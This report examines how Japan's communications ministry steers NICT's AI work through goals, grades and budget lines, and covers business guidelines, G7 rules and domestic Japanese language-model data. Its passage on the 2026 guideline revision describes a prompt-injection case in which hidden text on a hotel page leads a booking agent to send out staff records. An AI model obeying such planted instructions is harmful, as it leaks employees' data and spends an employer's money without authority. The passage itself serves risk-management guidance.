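# How Japan's communications ministry uses NICT to carry out its AI policy

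## How the ministry directs and funds NICT's AI work

Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), which is responsible for telecommunications, broadcasting and local government, is one of several bodies that make the country's policy on artificial intelligence (AI). It carries out part of that policy through the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), Japan's only public research institute for information and communications technology, which has its headquarters in Koganei in western Tokyo. NICT had 1,653 employees in April 2026, according to MIC's *令和８年度主要な政策に係る評価書* (2026), the ministry's evaluation of its own research policy. Much of their work has little to do with AI, such as keeping Japan's standard time, forecasting space weather, and studying optical fibre, radar and quantum communication. But since 2023 MIC has also paid NICT to supply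 Japanese text for training large language models (LLMs, the AI models that produce and analyse language). It has since given NICT two more AI jobs: building a system that tests such models, and hosting an international centre for AI experts.

The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) wrote the AI Guidelines for Business with MIC and is the main public funder of domestic models, meaning models that Japanese organisations develop. The Cabinet Office coordinates the ministries, adds up their AI spending, and runs studies under the AI Act that parliament passed in May 2025. The Japan AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) develops methods and criteria for evaluating AI safety, and MIC intends NICT's testing system to work in cooperation with the institute. Very roughly, METI pays for models, while MIC pays NICT for training data and a way to test the models.

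### From the law to the grade

NICT is a separate legal body, and MIC steers it mainly by setting its goals, grading its work and funding it. The legal basis is the Act on the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology. In *生成AI時代の情報通信技術*, a slide deck on communications technology in the age of generative AI, NICT executive Yutaka Kidawara (2025) summarizes the institute's main tasks under the act as researching the electromagnetic transmission of information and the use of radio waves, supporting others who do research in advanced communications and broadcasting, and promoting business in those fields. AI is not on that list, and language models fall under communications research, where NICT has long worked on machine translation and on answering questions from web pages.

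Within the limits of the act, the minister sets NICT's medium- to long-term goals, and NICT draws up its own plan for meeting them. The fifth goal period ran from April 2021 to March 2026, and the sixth runs from April 2026 to March 2031. During the fifth period, the Information and Communications Council, which advises MIC, studied which research fields the state and NICT should prioritize and how to put the results to use, according to MIC's *2025 White Paper on Information and Communications in Japan* (2025). The study took NICT's next set of goals into account.

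MIC's evaluation names "AI and communication" as one of NICT's four strategic areas for the sixth period, alongside cybersecurity, quantum communication and Beyond 5G, the generation of networks that Japan expects in the 2030s. The basic research topics include AI composite technology. Kidawara explains that a single LLM makes things up, produces ordinary ideas and leans towards whatever was common in its training data, so NICT wants to combine many different models that can check and complement one another. MIC places both the support for domestic LLMs and the *active evaluation platform* under this topic. The platform is NICT's planned system for automatically generating test questions, judging a model's answers and producing data to correct its faults. MIC lists the centre for AI experts separately, under NICT's external cooperation.

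MIC grades NICT's work every year and for the period as a whole, with comments from an advisory council on national research agencies. It gave NICT an overall S, the top grade, for the fifth period, after an A for each of the previous two.

NICT's overall S grade is based on its grades for individual items. It earned only a B for management and similar items, but an S for five research fields and the promotion of Beyond 5G, all of which MIC had marked as highly important. MIC considers the results in all-optical networks and optical satellite links the most remarkable. AI work is graded under a field called universal communication, where the goal was to build a large, high-quality store of Japanese training text. MIC credits NICT with building a collection from more than 70 billion web pages.

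The S is therefore a poor measure of NICT's AI work, and a worse one of MIC's AI policy. AI accounts for part of one item in six, and the grade comes from the ministry that set the goals and provides the money. The bureau that prepared the 2026 evaluation also runs the programmes in it. The advisory council includes outsiders (its chair, Takako Hashimoto, is a professor at Chiba University of Commerce), but the main comments that MIC reports from it are mild. The council said NICT should obtain more foreign patents and earn more from them, and do more to keep its staff, including good researchers. The concern about staff probably has some substance, since by Kidawara's figures 872 of NICT's roughly 1,430 people were on fixed-term contracts in April 2024.

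### The grant and the project money

MIC funds NICT's AI research through two channels. One is the operating grant, a yearly sum for NICT's regular work in all its fields. The grant has barely changed, from 30.01 billion yen in fiscal 2024 to 30.05 billion in fiscal 2025 and 30.10 billion in fiscal 2026.

The other channel is project money, which MIC ties to a named budget line. One line funds most of the generative-AI work, and up to fiscal 2025 its money came from supplementary budgets, which parliament passes during a fiscal year to add to the initial budget. Ministries often spend this money the following year. The amounts below come from four MIC papers: its budget measures for fiscal 2024, its budget measures for fiscal 2025, its draft budget of December 2025 and its priority measures for 2027.

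| Budget | Billion yen | Name of the line, in translation | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2023, supplementary | 10.0 | Data and risk response to strengthen LLM development in Japan | Training data at NICT; technology against false information and other risks of generative AI |
| Fiscal 2024, supplementary | 11.9 | Data to strengthen LLM development in Japan | Training data at NICT; trials of multilingual LLMs with other countries |
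| Fiscal 2025, supplementary | 38.3 | Data preparation and research on an active evaluation platform, to support trustworthy AI | Training data at NICT; research for the platform |
| Fiscal 2027, request only | 45.98 | Research on building an active evaluation platform and related work, to support trustworthy AI | The platform; test data; training data |

This budget line has been renamed three times, and its purpose has shifted too. In 2023 it was a data programme with a secondary aim of countering false information, which was dropped a year later. Then "trustworthy AI" replaced "LLM development" and the testing platform was added. By August 2026 data preparation was no longer in the name, although MIC still counts it among the purposes.

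The table also does not show how much NICT received. The 10.0 billion yen for fiscal 2023 included money for the work on false information, and a year later MIC described that year's data funding as only part of the sum. For fiscal 2027, MIC lists private firms as well as NICT as recipients and does not say how the money is divided between them. The entry covers contracted studies and subsidies towards computers and research costs. Presumably the firms do the studies and NICT gets most of the subsidy, since the platform is to be located at NICT, but this is a guess based on MIC's description of the work.

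Even with that caution, the 38.3 billion yen for fiscal 2025 is a large sum for an institute of NICT's size. It exceeds a full year's operating grant by about 27%, and the grant has to cover everything from time signals to quantum physics. NICT's largest AI task therefore depends on money outside its regular budget. MIC also evaluates the two kinds of funding differently. It judges NICT's general work by the institute's overall grade, but it judges the AI budget line through the government's yearly review of spending programmes, with numerical targets for each programme. An S grade for the institute therefore doesn't show whether the AI line met its targets.

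### Why supplementary budgets make planning hard

A research manager at NICT planning computer purchases and hiring in late summer 2025 would have found the ministry's budget request a poor guide to the following year's funding. Ministries submit their requests in August. The Cabinet Office's *令和８年度ＡＩ関連予算について*, a summary of the AI-related requests for fiscal 2026, lists 1.5 billion yen for MIC's work on LLM training data. MIC's draft budget in December included no initial funding for this work but 38.3 billion yen from the supplementary budget, about 25 times the summer request.

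This is a pleasant surprise for the manager, but the next surprise could be a bad one. Computers take time to buy and install, and engineers want to know whether their contracts will last. A testing system that has to keep up with new models needs staff every year, including years when the supplementary budget is small. Because its operating grant is flat, NICT has little slack to cover a shortfall.

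MIC has dealt with the problem of annual budgeting before, in network research. In 2022 the Information and Communications Council recommended a framework for multi-year budgeting of Beyond 5G research. Parliament amended the NICT act that December, and in March 2023 MIC set up a permanent fund at NICT, according to its white paper. NICT passes the money on to companies and universities. Because a fund can hold money from one year to the next, projects depend less on each year's budget vote. In its fiscal 2027 papers, MIC still budgets for AI through subsidies and contracts, without a similar fund.

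In its budget request (2026), MIC seeks the whole 45.98 billion yen for fiscal 2027 through the initial budget, where the AI line had zero the year before. All of it falls under a new category, the "strong and prosperous Japan" investment frame, for which MIC requests 503.3 billion yen across all its programmes. This is consistent with the state's move away from dependence on supplementary budgets, which MIC mentions in the same document in a passage on local government finance. MIC plans to continue the AI line up to fiscal 2030, when NICT's sixth goal period ends.

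It is less clear how much this would help NICT. With money from the initial budget, NICT knows the amount before the year starts. But parliament votes on that budget one year at a time, so a planned life up to 2030 comes with no committed money for the later years. A fund would give more security.

### Requests and totals

The fiscal 2027 figure is MIC's request. The finance ministry and parliament decide the final amount, which can be lower or higher than the request, as the fiscal 2026 budget shows. MIC requested 13.0 billion yen for the Beyond 5G fund and received 11.5 billion. It also requested 1.5 billion yen for training data in the initial budget, but that budget included nothing for it. AI requests across all ministries totaled 188.9 billion yen, plus some items with no amount yet specified, and the eventual budget was 502.7 billion yen.

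That government-wide total comes from the Cabinet Office's *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について*, a later sheet with the same title as the summary of requests. The total is more than two and a half times the fiscal 2025 figure of 196.9 billion yen. The increase is due to one item, 387.3 billion yen for METI's work on foundation models (large general-purpose models) for robots and other physical machines. That item is 77% of the total and about ten times MIC's 38.3 billion yen, which suggests that METI leads on building models.

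The Cabinet Office's total is a poor guide to MIC's share. The largest MIC item listed is 11.5 billion yen for the Beyond 5G fund, which pays for network research rather than NICT's language-model work, though one can defend counting it because AI services need fast networks. The total also seems to omit the 38.3 billion yen for the ministry's main generative-AI programme, presumably because that money came from the fiscal 2025 supplementary budget. The Cabinet Office sorts the total into four groups, and none has 38.3 billion yen left after subtracting its itemised sums.

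### The rest of the fiscal 2027 request

Several smaller requests also involve NICT. MIC asks for 1.5 billion yen, all of it for NICT, to improve the institute's equipment for measuring brain activity and to build a database of the results, which firms and researchers could share and use to develop AI. Another 9.86 billion yen would help Japanese AI companies expand abroad, above all in the developing countries of the Indo-Pacific. NICT would prepare data in many languages, while companies and academic institutions would handle trials, training and matchmaking with local partners. Two cybersecurity requests in the same budget round also go through NICT and include some AI work: 6.55 billion yen for threat data and defensive research, and 8.66 billion yen for training security staff, including exercises against attackers who misuse advanced AI.

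MIC's work on rules for AI costs far less. The ministry requests 370 million yen for international cooperation on AI governance, up from 280 million in fiscal 2026, and some of this goes to the expert centre inside NICT. It requests 45 million yen, the same as the year before, for studies on updating the AI Guidelines for Business and making them better known. The request for the testing and data line is about a thousand times that amount. Large-scale computing is expensive, while revising guidelines takes mostly meetings, surveys and drafting. Guidelines can still shape what companies do, even if they cost little to produce. MIC uses NICT for the parts of its AI policy that need machines, data and researchers, and contracts the guideline studies out to private firms.

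## The AI Guidelines for Business and the Hiroshima AI Process

The guidelines that MIC pays contractors to study combine three older documents. According to MIC's budget measures for fiscal 2024, MIC wrote draft guidelines for AI developers in July 2017 and guidelines on AI use in August 2019, and METI issued governance guidelines in January 2022. The two MIC texts set out and explained principles, while METI's was more practical, giving companies goals and hypothetical examples of how to reach them. A company that trained a model and also sold a service based on it had reason to consult all three.

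The spread of generative AI prompted the merger. In May 2023 the AI Strategy Council, a government advisory body, listed the issues the technology raised. MIC and METI set out to produce a single text, each working through its own expert panel. They published a draft in December 2023, took public comments for a month from 20 January 2024, and released version 1.0 on 19 April, according to their overview of that version, *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.0版）概要* (2024).

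The same two panels prepare the revisions. In July 2025 a METI official said in a presentation that the ministries update the text about once or twice a year, with no fixed schedule. Version 1.1 came out in March 2025 and version 1.2 on 31 March 2026. Version 1.2 was still the latest in August 2026, according to a newsletter from the law firm One Asia Lawyers.

### Developers, providers and business users

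MIC and METI's guidelines are for everyone who develops, provides or uses AI in business, including public bodies. The table gives examples of what the ministries ask of each group. The examples come from their overview of the current version, *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版）概要* (2026), and their summary of the 2026 changes.

| Group | Role | Examples of general duties | Examples added in 2026, mainly for AI agents |
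|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Build AI systems, including training models and adjusting them later | Check data and models for unfair bias; document the development process | Keep the data handled to the necessary minimum; check that nobody has maliciously altered a model |
| Providers | Build AI into a product or service and supply it | Stay within the uses the developer set; tell customers about foreseeable risks | Limit an agent's permissions and tools; build in a point where a person decides |
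| Business users | Use AI in their own work | Follow the provider's terms; avoid entering confidential data improperly | Review an agent's activity regularly; have a person judge outputs that could do serious harm |

One company can belong to more than one group. If it trains an existing model further on its own data and sells the result as a service, it is both a developer and a provider.

The guidelines exclude consumers and data providers, meaning organisations that supply data for training or using AI. The main text of version 1.2 makes the businesses that receive such data responsible for handling it. NICT seems to be excluded when it supplies Japanese text to model developers. The guidelines would presumably apply to any model that NICT builds itself, since they cover public bodies and their definition of a developer includes businesses that do AI research.

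The same ten principles apply to all three groups. Each business should act on seven of them itself: human-centredness, safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency and accountability. The ministries expect businesses to pursue the other three, education, fair competition and innovation, together with the rest of society. The principles are general, and most of the practical help is in a separate appendix of checklists, worksheets and hypothetical cases. Businesses are also supposed to match their precautions to the risk, judged by how bad the harm could be and how likely it is.

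### What version 1.2 changed on AI agents

Version 1.2 added definitions of AI agents and physical AI. The ministries define AI agents as AI systems that sense their environment and act autonomously to reach a specific goal, and they specify in a footnote that partial autonomy is enough. Physical AI takes in information from sensors and moves or handles things in the real world, as a robot does.

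One of the new examples is an agent that suggests and books travel. A firm might build one on another company's model and sell it to employers for business trips. Unlike a chatbot that only recommends hotels, the agent spends money when it books one, and it may need access to calendars, payment systems and staff records. An attacker could hide instructions in a hotel's web page and get the agent to send those records to someone else. The ministries added both risks in this example, attacks written in ordinary language and agents that leak internal data while working with outside systems. Under version 1.2, the firm selling the agent should restrict its access and build in human judgement, for instance by having an employee approve each payment, and the employer should check the record of what the agent did.

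The ministries also warn developers that when an LLM gives grounds for a decision, it is producing a plausible reason, not explaining the internal process that led to it. This warning is useful because asking an agent why it did something is the obvious way to audit it.

The revision covers agentic AI, the ministries' term for systems in which several agents work together, in less detail. The ministries gave it a footnote and a remark that it could amplify risks, and postponed fuller treatment until the following fiscal year. But in July 2026 the cabinet adopted its second AI Basic Plan, which makes adapting to agentic AI one of its main aims, according to a Cabinet Office presentation from that month. Companies running teams of agents therefore had little specific guidance from the ministries just as the government was urging companies to adopt such systems. The revision was published five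 months after MIC's expert panel collected comments for it in October 2025, which is fairly quick for a government text. But the guidelines are revised only about once a year, so leaving a topic out of one version delays guidance on it for a long time.

The ministries also made explicit that developers are responsible for further training to align a model with human intentions and values, while providers should consider guardrails and safe prompt design. They moved discriminatory output from the technical risks to the ethical and legal ones, because technical features alone are not enough to determine whether an output is discriminatory.

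### How the AI Promotion Act fits in

The AI Promotion Act of May 2025 came more than a year after the first version of the guidelines, and it did not make them binding. It took full effect on 1 September 2025. One Asia Lawyers count only Article 7 of its 28 articles as really addressed to companies. The Act requires businesses to cooperate with government measures but has no penalties. It also allows the government to study cases in which AI has infringed people's rights, and to give businesses guidance and advice.

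Article 13 provides for a government guideline on the proper development and use of AI, in line with international norms. The AI Strategy Headquarters, which the prime minister chairs and all other ministers belong to, adopted this guideline on 19 December 2025. It lists the same ten elements as the AI Guidelines for Business in a different order, so the two are easy to confuse. They differ mostly in audience and detail. The Article 13 guideline is for everyone, including ordinary citizens, while MIC and METI's text gives businesses more precise guidance.

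This arrangement may not last, because the cabinet promised in the second AI Basic Plan to review the rules actively and continuously, including the Act itself. A review could lead to binding duties for companies, but the Cabinet Office's outline of the plan doesn't commit the government to any.

### The Hiroshima AI Process

MIC and METI wrote the guidelines while Japan was leading talks on international AI rules. Japan held the G7 presidency in 2023, and after the Hiroshima summit that May, the group launched the Hiroshima AI Process to work out rules for generative AI. In October, the G7 leaders issued eleven guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems, including foundation models and generative AI.

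The principles cover risks before and after release, openness about what a system can and cannot do, sharing information about incidents, security, ways to identify AI-generated content, and the protection of personal data and intellectual property. In December 2023, the G7's digital ministers extended them to everyone involved with AI, where relevant, and added a twelfth on responsible use. The same month, MIC and METI published their draft guidelines, which incorporated the G7 texts.

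Countries that support the spirit of the process formed the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group in May 2024. It had 70 member countries and regions by August 2026, according to MIC's priority measures for 2027. This membership is good evidence of diplomatic reach but weaker evidence of changes in practice, because supporting the spirit of a process commits a government to very little. MIC seems to recognise this, and for fiscal 2027 it plans to hold the group's fourth in-person meeting in Japan and to work with the World Bank and others to train officials from developing member countries.

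Companies have more to do under the reporting framework, which the G7 agreed on in December 2024 and which began operating in February 2025. Organisations voluntarily report how they follow the code of conduct, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes their answers online. By March 2026 it had published answers from 25 organisations, nine of them Japanese companies. Japan is well represented, but 25 is a small number for a process that 70 governments support.

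### One duty from the G7 to the company

Under the first G7 principle, developers should identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout development, including before a system goes on the market. The code of conduct adds that this should include internal and independent external testing, for example by red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

Under the AI Guidelines for Business, developers of ordinary systems should aim for performance that holds up in unexpected conditions, check for unfair bias, and keep records that allow later verification. For advanced systems, MIC and METI refer developers to the G7 code, so the guidelines themselves add little to developers' duties for the systems with the highest stakes. The ministries do point to Japan AISI's guides on how to evaluate and red-team systems. A footnote also mentions NICT's research on the active evaluation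 platform, which could one day give developers a common way to check their models.

The last layer is what companies say in public. Nine Japanese answers are on the OECD's website, and the appendix to the guidelines has accounts by NEC, Toshiba, Fujitsu, SoftBank and NTT Data of how they govern their AI. The ministries say in their summary of the 2026 changes that the updated accounts explain, with examples, how these companies organise and carry out risk analysis, and how they have strengthened their internal rules. This is decent evidence that some large companies have procedures. But the summary mentions no test results for a particular model, which an outsider would want to see before trusting a new Japanese model.

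### Rules that nobody has to follow

The main criticism of the guidelines is that they are voluntary. A developer that does no testing faces no penalty under the guidelines or the AI Promotion Act. The companies that choose to comply presumably have reputations to protect, and they may not be the ones that most need rules.

MIC and METI explain in the main text of version 1.2 why they set goals and leave the means to businesses. Japan has a shrinking workforce and hopes AI can make up for some of the lost labour. Laws take time to pass and put into force, and they lag behind the technology. Detailed legal duties could also hold back innovation. The ministries add that a company whose precautions look inadequate to the public could lose business.

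Existing laws still apply, including privacy law, copyright law and industry-specific rules. The Act has no penalties, but One Asia Lawyers warns companies not to conclude that they can therefore do nothing. In the firm's view, the Article 13 guideline and the AI Guidelines for Business set the standards of conduct in practice.

The argument about speed is a strong reason to keep technical detail out of the law. It is a weaker reason to avoid all binding duties, since a short law could require developers of advanced models to test them and leave the methods to guidelines. The argument about reputation depends on outsiders being able to see what a company did, and so far the reporting framework lets them see only some of it.

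There is some indirect evidence on how widely businesses use the guidelines. The ministries surveyed businesses for the 2026 revision, and their expert panels pointed out that the text was getting longer and had to work for local governments and small businesses new to AI governance. METI then drafted a short guide for beginners, and MIC planned a simple rule-based chatbot to help readers find relevant passages. These measures suggest that many intended readers find the guidelines hard to use. In a 2024 MIC survey cited by the Cabinet Office, 55.2% of Japanese companies used generative AI in their work, so the potential readership is large. Only nine companies report to the OECD, but its reporting framework is meant for developers of advanced systems, a much smaller group.

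### NICT as host of the GPAI Tokyo centre

NICT's clearest role in this part of MIC's policy is hosting the Tokyo centre that supports experts who work with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI). Governments, companies, researchers and civic groups set up GPAI in 2020 to promote responsible AI through practical projects. Japan chaired GPAI in late 2023 and proposed the centre to gather evidence for policy on generative AI. The G7's digital ministers welcomed the centre's future projects in a statement on 1 December 2023, according to MIC's *Establishment of the GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center* (2024). GPAI's ministers approved the proposal on 13 December, according to NICT's *Establishment of GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center* (2024). The centre opened in July 2024.

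The centre, now called the Tokyo Centre of the GPAI Expert Community, is the third of its kind, after those in Paris and Montreal. According to its website, it gives operational and administrative help to projects by outside experts. GPAI partnered with the OECD in the month the centre opened, so the Tokyo staff now plan new projects in consultation with the OECD.

The centre's most concrete result is a toolkit from its project on the Safety and Assurance of Generative AI (SAFE). The toolkit gives policymakers, researchers and developers a structured overview of the risks of general-purpose AI and the measures against them. Staff showed it to visitors at NICT's headquarters in June 2025, according to the GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center's *Exhibiting at NICT Open House 2025* (2025).

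A month earlier the centre had held a two-day workshop in Tokyo. Experts and officials discussed future projects on AI in developing countries, compatibility between national rules, multilingual AI and open-source AI, according to the event page, the GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center's *Tokyo Innovation*. NICT's president and an MIC vice-minister both spoke at the opening, according to New Breeze's *GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center* (2025). The centre also studies agentic AI, the topic that MIC and METI put off in version 1.2. In 2025 it took over as secretariat of a student research project that the Ema Laboratory, a Japanese research group, had run since 2021.

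This work is useful but modest compared with what MIC hoped for. In its budget measures for fiscal 2025, the ministry expected the centre's projects to give Japan a part in shaping international rules on generative AI and to help Japanese industry. A toolkit, a workshop and a student programme could contribute to these goals over time, but showing that they already have would require evidence that regulators or developers use the toolkit.

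NICT has also followed the revision of the business guidelines. Its AI research and development promotion unit attended the meetings of MIC's experts on 16 February and 12 March 2026 as an observer, alongside other research institutes and many government offices. The attendance lists are in MIC's summaries of the two meetings, *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 ＡＩガバナンス検討会（第 29 回） 議事概要* (2026) and *AIネットワーク社会推進会議(第 32回) AIガバナンス検討会(第 30回) 合同会議 議事概要* (2026). Neither these lists nor the ministries' accounts of the 2024 drafting and the Hiroshima process document any role for NICT in writing the guidelines or the G7 texts. Individual NICT researchers may still have contributed, for example through a working group.

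## Supplying Japanese training data for domestic language models

NICT's role is much clearer in MIC's work on training data. Companies need an enormous amount of text to train an LLM from scratch, and good Japanese text is scarce, but NICT has a large archive of web pages to draw on.

### Why the government wants domestic models

In its August 2026 review of research policy, MIC predicts that generative AI will become essential infrastructure. It cites economic security concerns and AI's difficulty with knowledge, culture and customs particular to Japan. In October 2026, NICT and two companies warned that a foreign provider could suddenly change or stop a service, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *生成AIを「きわどい質問」で点検し続ける基盤、来年度の運用目指す NICT・PFN・さくら* (2026).

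Officials also worry about data flowing abroad and about what foreign models have learned, according to The Yomiuri Shimbun's *Japan to develop domestic AI model with government support* (2025). One government source feared that the models learn data "unacceptable from Japan's point of view". The newspaper gave the example of Itsunori Onodera, then policy chief of the Liberal Democratic Party, who asked the Chinese model DeepSeek whether the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China claims, were Japanese territory. It answered that they belonged to China.

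NICT's researchers put more weight on culture. In *NICTにおける国産LLM開発の取り組み*, a presentation of 5 March 2025, Torisawa (2025) warned that models trained mostly on English could drown out Japan's views and identity. He asked whether people a few generations from now would still be able to tell Japanese anime from Disney's. He also warned that fees paid to foreign AI companies could turn the Japanese into "digital tenant farmers".

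On 2 December 2025 the digital minister, Hisashi Matsumoto, said that LLMs suited to Japanese vocabulary and respectful of Japan's culture and values were important if officials were to use generative AI and keep the public's trust. His statement appears in the Digital Agency's *ガバメントAI（源内）で用いる国産の大規模言語モデル（LLM）の選定結果* (2026), on its selection of domestic models.

Some of these worries can be addressed without Japanese training data. A ministry could download a foreign model with open weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and run it in a Japanese data centre. The ministry's data would stay in Japan, and the foreign developer could not switch the model off. Only the worries about knowledge, culture and values depend on what a model learned in training, so they are the best argument for NICT's programme.

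### From web pages to training text

NICT has collected web pages since 2008, long before it planned to train LLMs on them. One of its earlier systems, WISDOM X, searches billions of pages to answer questions. According to Torisawa, NICT at first treated generative AI as basic research because of privacy law and the risk of fake news, but changed its approach after ChatGPT appeared. By March 2025 it was collecting about 20 million pages a day and had stored 66 billion, mostly in Japanese. Torisawa estimated that the archive held about five times as much Japanese text as Common Crawl, a public web archive that many AI developers use.

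Much of the text on a typical web page, such as menus, advertisements and text copied from elsewhere, is useless for training language models. Developers often remove it with handwritten rules. NICT had people pick out what looked useful from 2.75 million sentences of Japanese web text. It used their choices to train a classifier based on BERT, a small language model, and ran the classifier over 38.1 billion pages. Removing duplicates then left 22.9 terabytes of text, according to NICT's *LLMの事前学習のための学習環境の構築や環境検証のための小規模なモデルの開発*, a summary of its early 2025 training runs.

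A classifier can detect qualities that are hard to write down as a rule, but it also applies the preferences of the people who chose its example sentences to the whole collection. If they preferred formal prose, for instance, the classifier would tend to remove dialect and casual conversation, which are part of the culture the programme is meant to preserve.

In fiscal 2025 NICT produced a larger set, 44.3 TB from 70 billion pages. Both sets average roughly 600 bytes per page collected, or about 200 Japanese characters in the usual encoding. NICT therefore seems to discard most of what it collects, and to have nearly doubled its data by processing more pages rather than accepting worse text.

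NICT also trains models to find out which data work. By March 2025 it had built prototypes with between 13 billion and 311 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. It found that the quality and amount of data, and the training settings, often affected performance in unexpected ways. In early 2025 it trained two more models from scratch, with 8 billion and 16 billion parameters, on a 2.7 TB sample. The training took 12 machines about 45 to 50 days and was a trial for a much larger run.

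### Who can use the data

Japanese companies get the data through joint research with NICT, which also shares prototype models and what it has learned from training them. One partner is SB Intuitions, a SoftBank subsidiary that develops the Sarashina models. NICT (2026) announced that it and the company had begun joint research on LLM safety on 18 February. NICT supplies language resources and methods for detecting inappropriate output, and SB Intuitions trains the models on SoftBank's computers.

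Copyright is one obstacle to putting the whole collection online. Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act allows people to use works for data analysis, including AI training, without permission, unless this would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests. If anyone could download the collection, people could also use it to read the works, which goes beyond analysis. With a research contract, NICT can control who receives the text and what they do with it. Privacy is presumably another reason not to publish the collection, since billions of web pages contain a lot of personal information.

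Under this arrangement, a university group or a small start-up must become NICT's research partner before it can use the text, and outsiders cannot inspect the text for errors or bias. This is awkward for MIC, which justifies the programme partly by the need for trustworthy AI, especially as the Yomiuri reported that officials were worried about how little they knew about foreign models' training data.

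### From NICT's archive to PLaMo

The programme's best-documented product is PLaMo, a family of models from the Tokyo company Preferred Networks (PFN). On 18 September 2025, NICT, PFN and the cloud company Sakura Internet signed a basic agreement to develop and offer generative AI entirely within Japan. NICT would supply data, PFN would build a successor to its PLaMo models by spring 2026, and Sakura would offer it to customers from its data centres. The partners also agreed to work on testing AI models. About 150 local governments were already using PLaMo, according to MIC.

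In the same fiscal year, NICT assembled 12 TB of Japanese text, partly from its own collection and partly from synthetic (machine-generated) text that PFN provided, and trained its own model with 208 billion parameters from scratch. According to NICT's project summary, *世界最大級の高品質な日本語データを用いた日本文化、アイデンティティーに忠実なLLMの構築*, joint research with PFN produced three smaller models, with 2 billion, 8 billion and 31 billion parameters. PFN published these as PLaMo 3 NICT and developed its commercial model, PLaMo 3.0 Prime, from them.

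A test version of PLaMo 3.0 Prime came out in March 2026, and PFN began selling the finished model on 22 June. Sakura added it to its service on 4 August. PLaMo 3.1 Prime followed on 27 October and also started from a model developed with NICT. The partners therefore delivered roughly what they had promised, close to the planned date.

The phrase "entirely within Japan" describes the companies and data centres better than it describes the training data. Preferred Networks (PFN) made an April 2026 version of the 31-billion-parameter model by distillation, which means training it to imitate a larger model, in this case one with 120 billion parameters. The larger model learned from 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), of which about 44% were English and 31% Japanese. The rest was code and other material. The data included public collections from foreign organisations such as Hugging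 Face and Nvidia, according to the model's documentation, *PLaMo 3 NICT 2604 31B Base*. A model needs English and code to be useful at many tasks, but this mixture makes it hard to tell how much of PLaMo's ability comes from NICT's text.

The public can download the joint models, but businesses with yearly revenue above 1 billion yen need a separate licence from PFN. PFN has not released the weights of PLaMo 3.0 Prime (Morishige, 2026, *I tried PLaMo 3.0 Prime*). At launch, PFN charged 60 yen per million input tokens and 250 yen per million output tokens for the model.

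### How good the PLaMo models are

The published scores are mixed, and nearly all come from PFN. The company said that PLaMo 3.0 Prime matched or beat similarly priced foreign models at following instructions, holding conversations, using software tools and answering medical questions. But it also reported that the October version, PLaMo 3.1 Prime, scored below every rival it was compared with in mathematics, coding and answering questions through web search, according to Akinai (2026), in *PFN、国産生成AI「PLaMo 3.1 Prime」公開 Deep Research搭載、閉域でも調査*.

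PLaMo does better on narrower tasks. According to PFN's figures, its 31-billion-parameter translation model, built on PLaMo 3, averaged higher across four translation tests than OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra (Yang, 2026, *PFN 发布 PLaMo 3 Translate 31B 模型*). Translation into and out of Japanese is the kind of task where one would hope Japanese data helps.

PFN's finance model is more informative, because PFN reported scores from before and after a change in the data. It further trained the 8-billion-parameter model from the joint research, mainly on Japanese financial text. The average score on a test of Japanese financial knowledge rose from 48.0 to 55.8, according to FinWave Japan's *Preferred Networks、金融特化の小規模言語モデルPLaMo 3.0 Finを公開* (2026). Google's Gemma 4 E4B scored 45.6, but Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, which is not a Japanese finance model, scored 60.1. On questions from the exam for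 securities sales staff, which cover Japanese rules and practice, PFN's model beat Qwen by 14 points. So specialised Japanese data probably helps most with questions specific to Japan, while a strong foreign model of about the same size can still score higher overall.

### The Digital Agency's trial

The government's Digital Agency is comparing models from five Japanese companies in Government AI GENAI (*Gennai* in Japanese), a system for about 180,000 government employees. It runs three of them on Sakura's cloud: NTT Data's tsuzumi 2, Fujitsu's Takane 32B and PFN's PLaMo 2.0 Prime. Officials choose the answer they prefer without knowing which model produced it. The agency scheduled several rounds from September to November 2026, according to its *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models*.

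The trial uses PLaMo 2.0, the generation before the joint models with NICT. *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (Chubachi, Fujita and colleagues, 2025), published 13 days before the three-party agreement, describes that generation, whose Japanese web text came from Common Crawl. A win for PLaMo in the trial would therefore be good news for PFN but would be almost no evidence about NICT's data.

The selection process matters to MIC's programme because it gives developers a reason to care where their text comes from. Applicants had to explain how they collected training data, kept pirated material out, and complied with copyright and privacy law. They also had to answer 50 questions they first saw during an online test. One sample question asks for the main contents of a 2018 "Tokyo Digital Security Treaty", which does not exist. Another category of questions covers Japanese history and the government's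 official positions.

The companies provide their models free of charge during fiscal 2026. The agency plans to publish a summary of the results this winter and to buy the best models from fiscal 2027. Blind comparisons by officials would be more independent than a developer's own scores, although people may prefer a fluent answer to a correct one.

### MIC's targets and results

MIC judges the data programme by how much data NICT makes available and how many developers use it. The volumes below are percentages of the amount at the time of the fiscal 2023 contract.

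| Fiscal year | Data volume, target | Data volume, result | Users, target | Users, result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 300% | 514% | None set | – |
| 2024 | 1,000% | 2,743% | 5 | 1 |
| 2025 | 5,714% | 8,457% | 5 | 5 |
| 2026 | 8,743% | Not yet known | 5 | Not yet known |

NICT exceeded its target for the volume of text every year, and in fiscal 2024 it produced almost three times as much as planned. But only one developer used the data that year. The number of users reached its target the following year.

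The percentages are so large partly because the baseline was small. MIC does not give the baseline in terabytes, but all of its figures fit one of about 0.35 TB, which would put the fiscal 2025 result at 29.6 TB. These amounts are inferred from the percentages, and the true baseline could be different.

Few Japanese organisations have the money and computers to train an LLM from scratch, so five users may not be as low a figure for a national programme as it sounds. The count would be more useful if MIC published who the users were and what they did with the data, because a company that trained its main product on several terabytes counts the same as one that tried a sample and gave up.

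NICT could meet both of its data targets for fiscal 2026 by doing little more than keeping its current partners. The volume target is only about 3% above what NICT had already achieved, and the user target has stayed at five. MIC has presumably shifted its ambitions to the testing platform.

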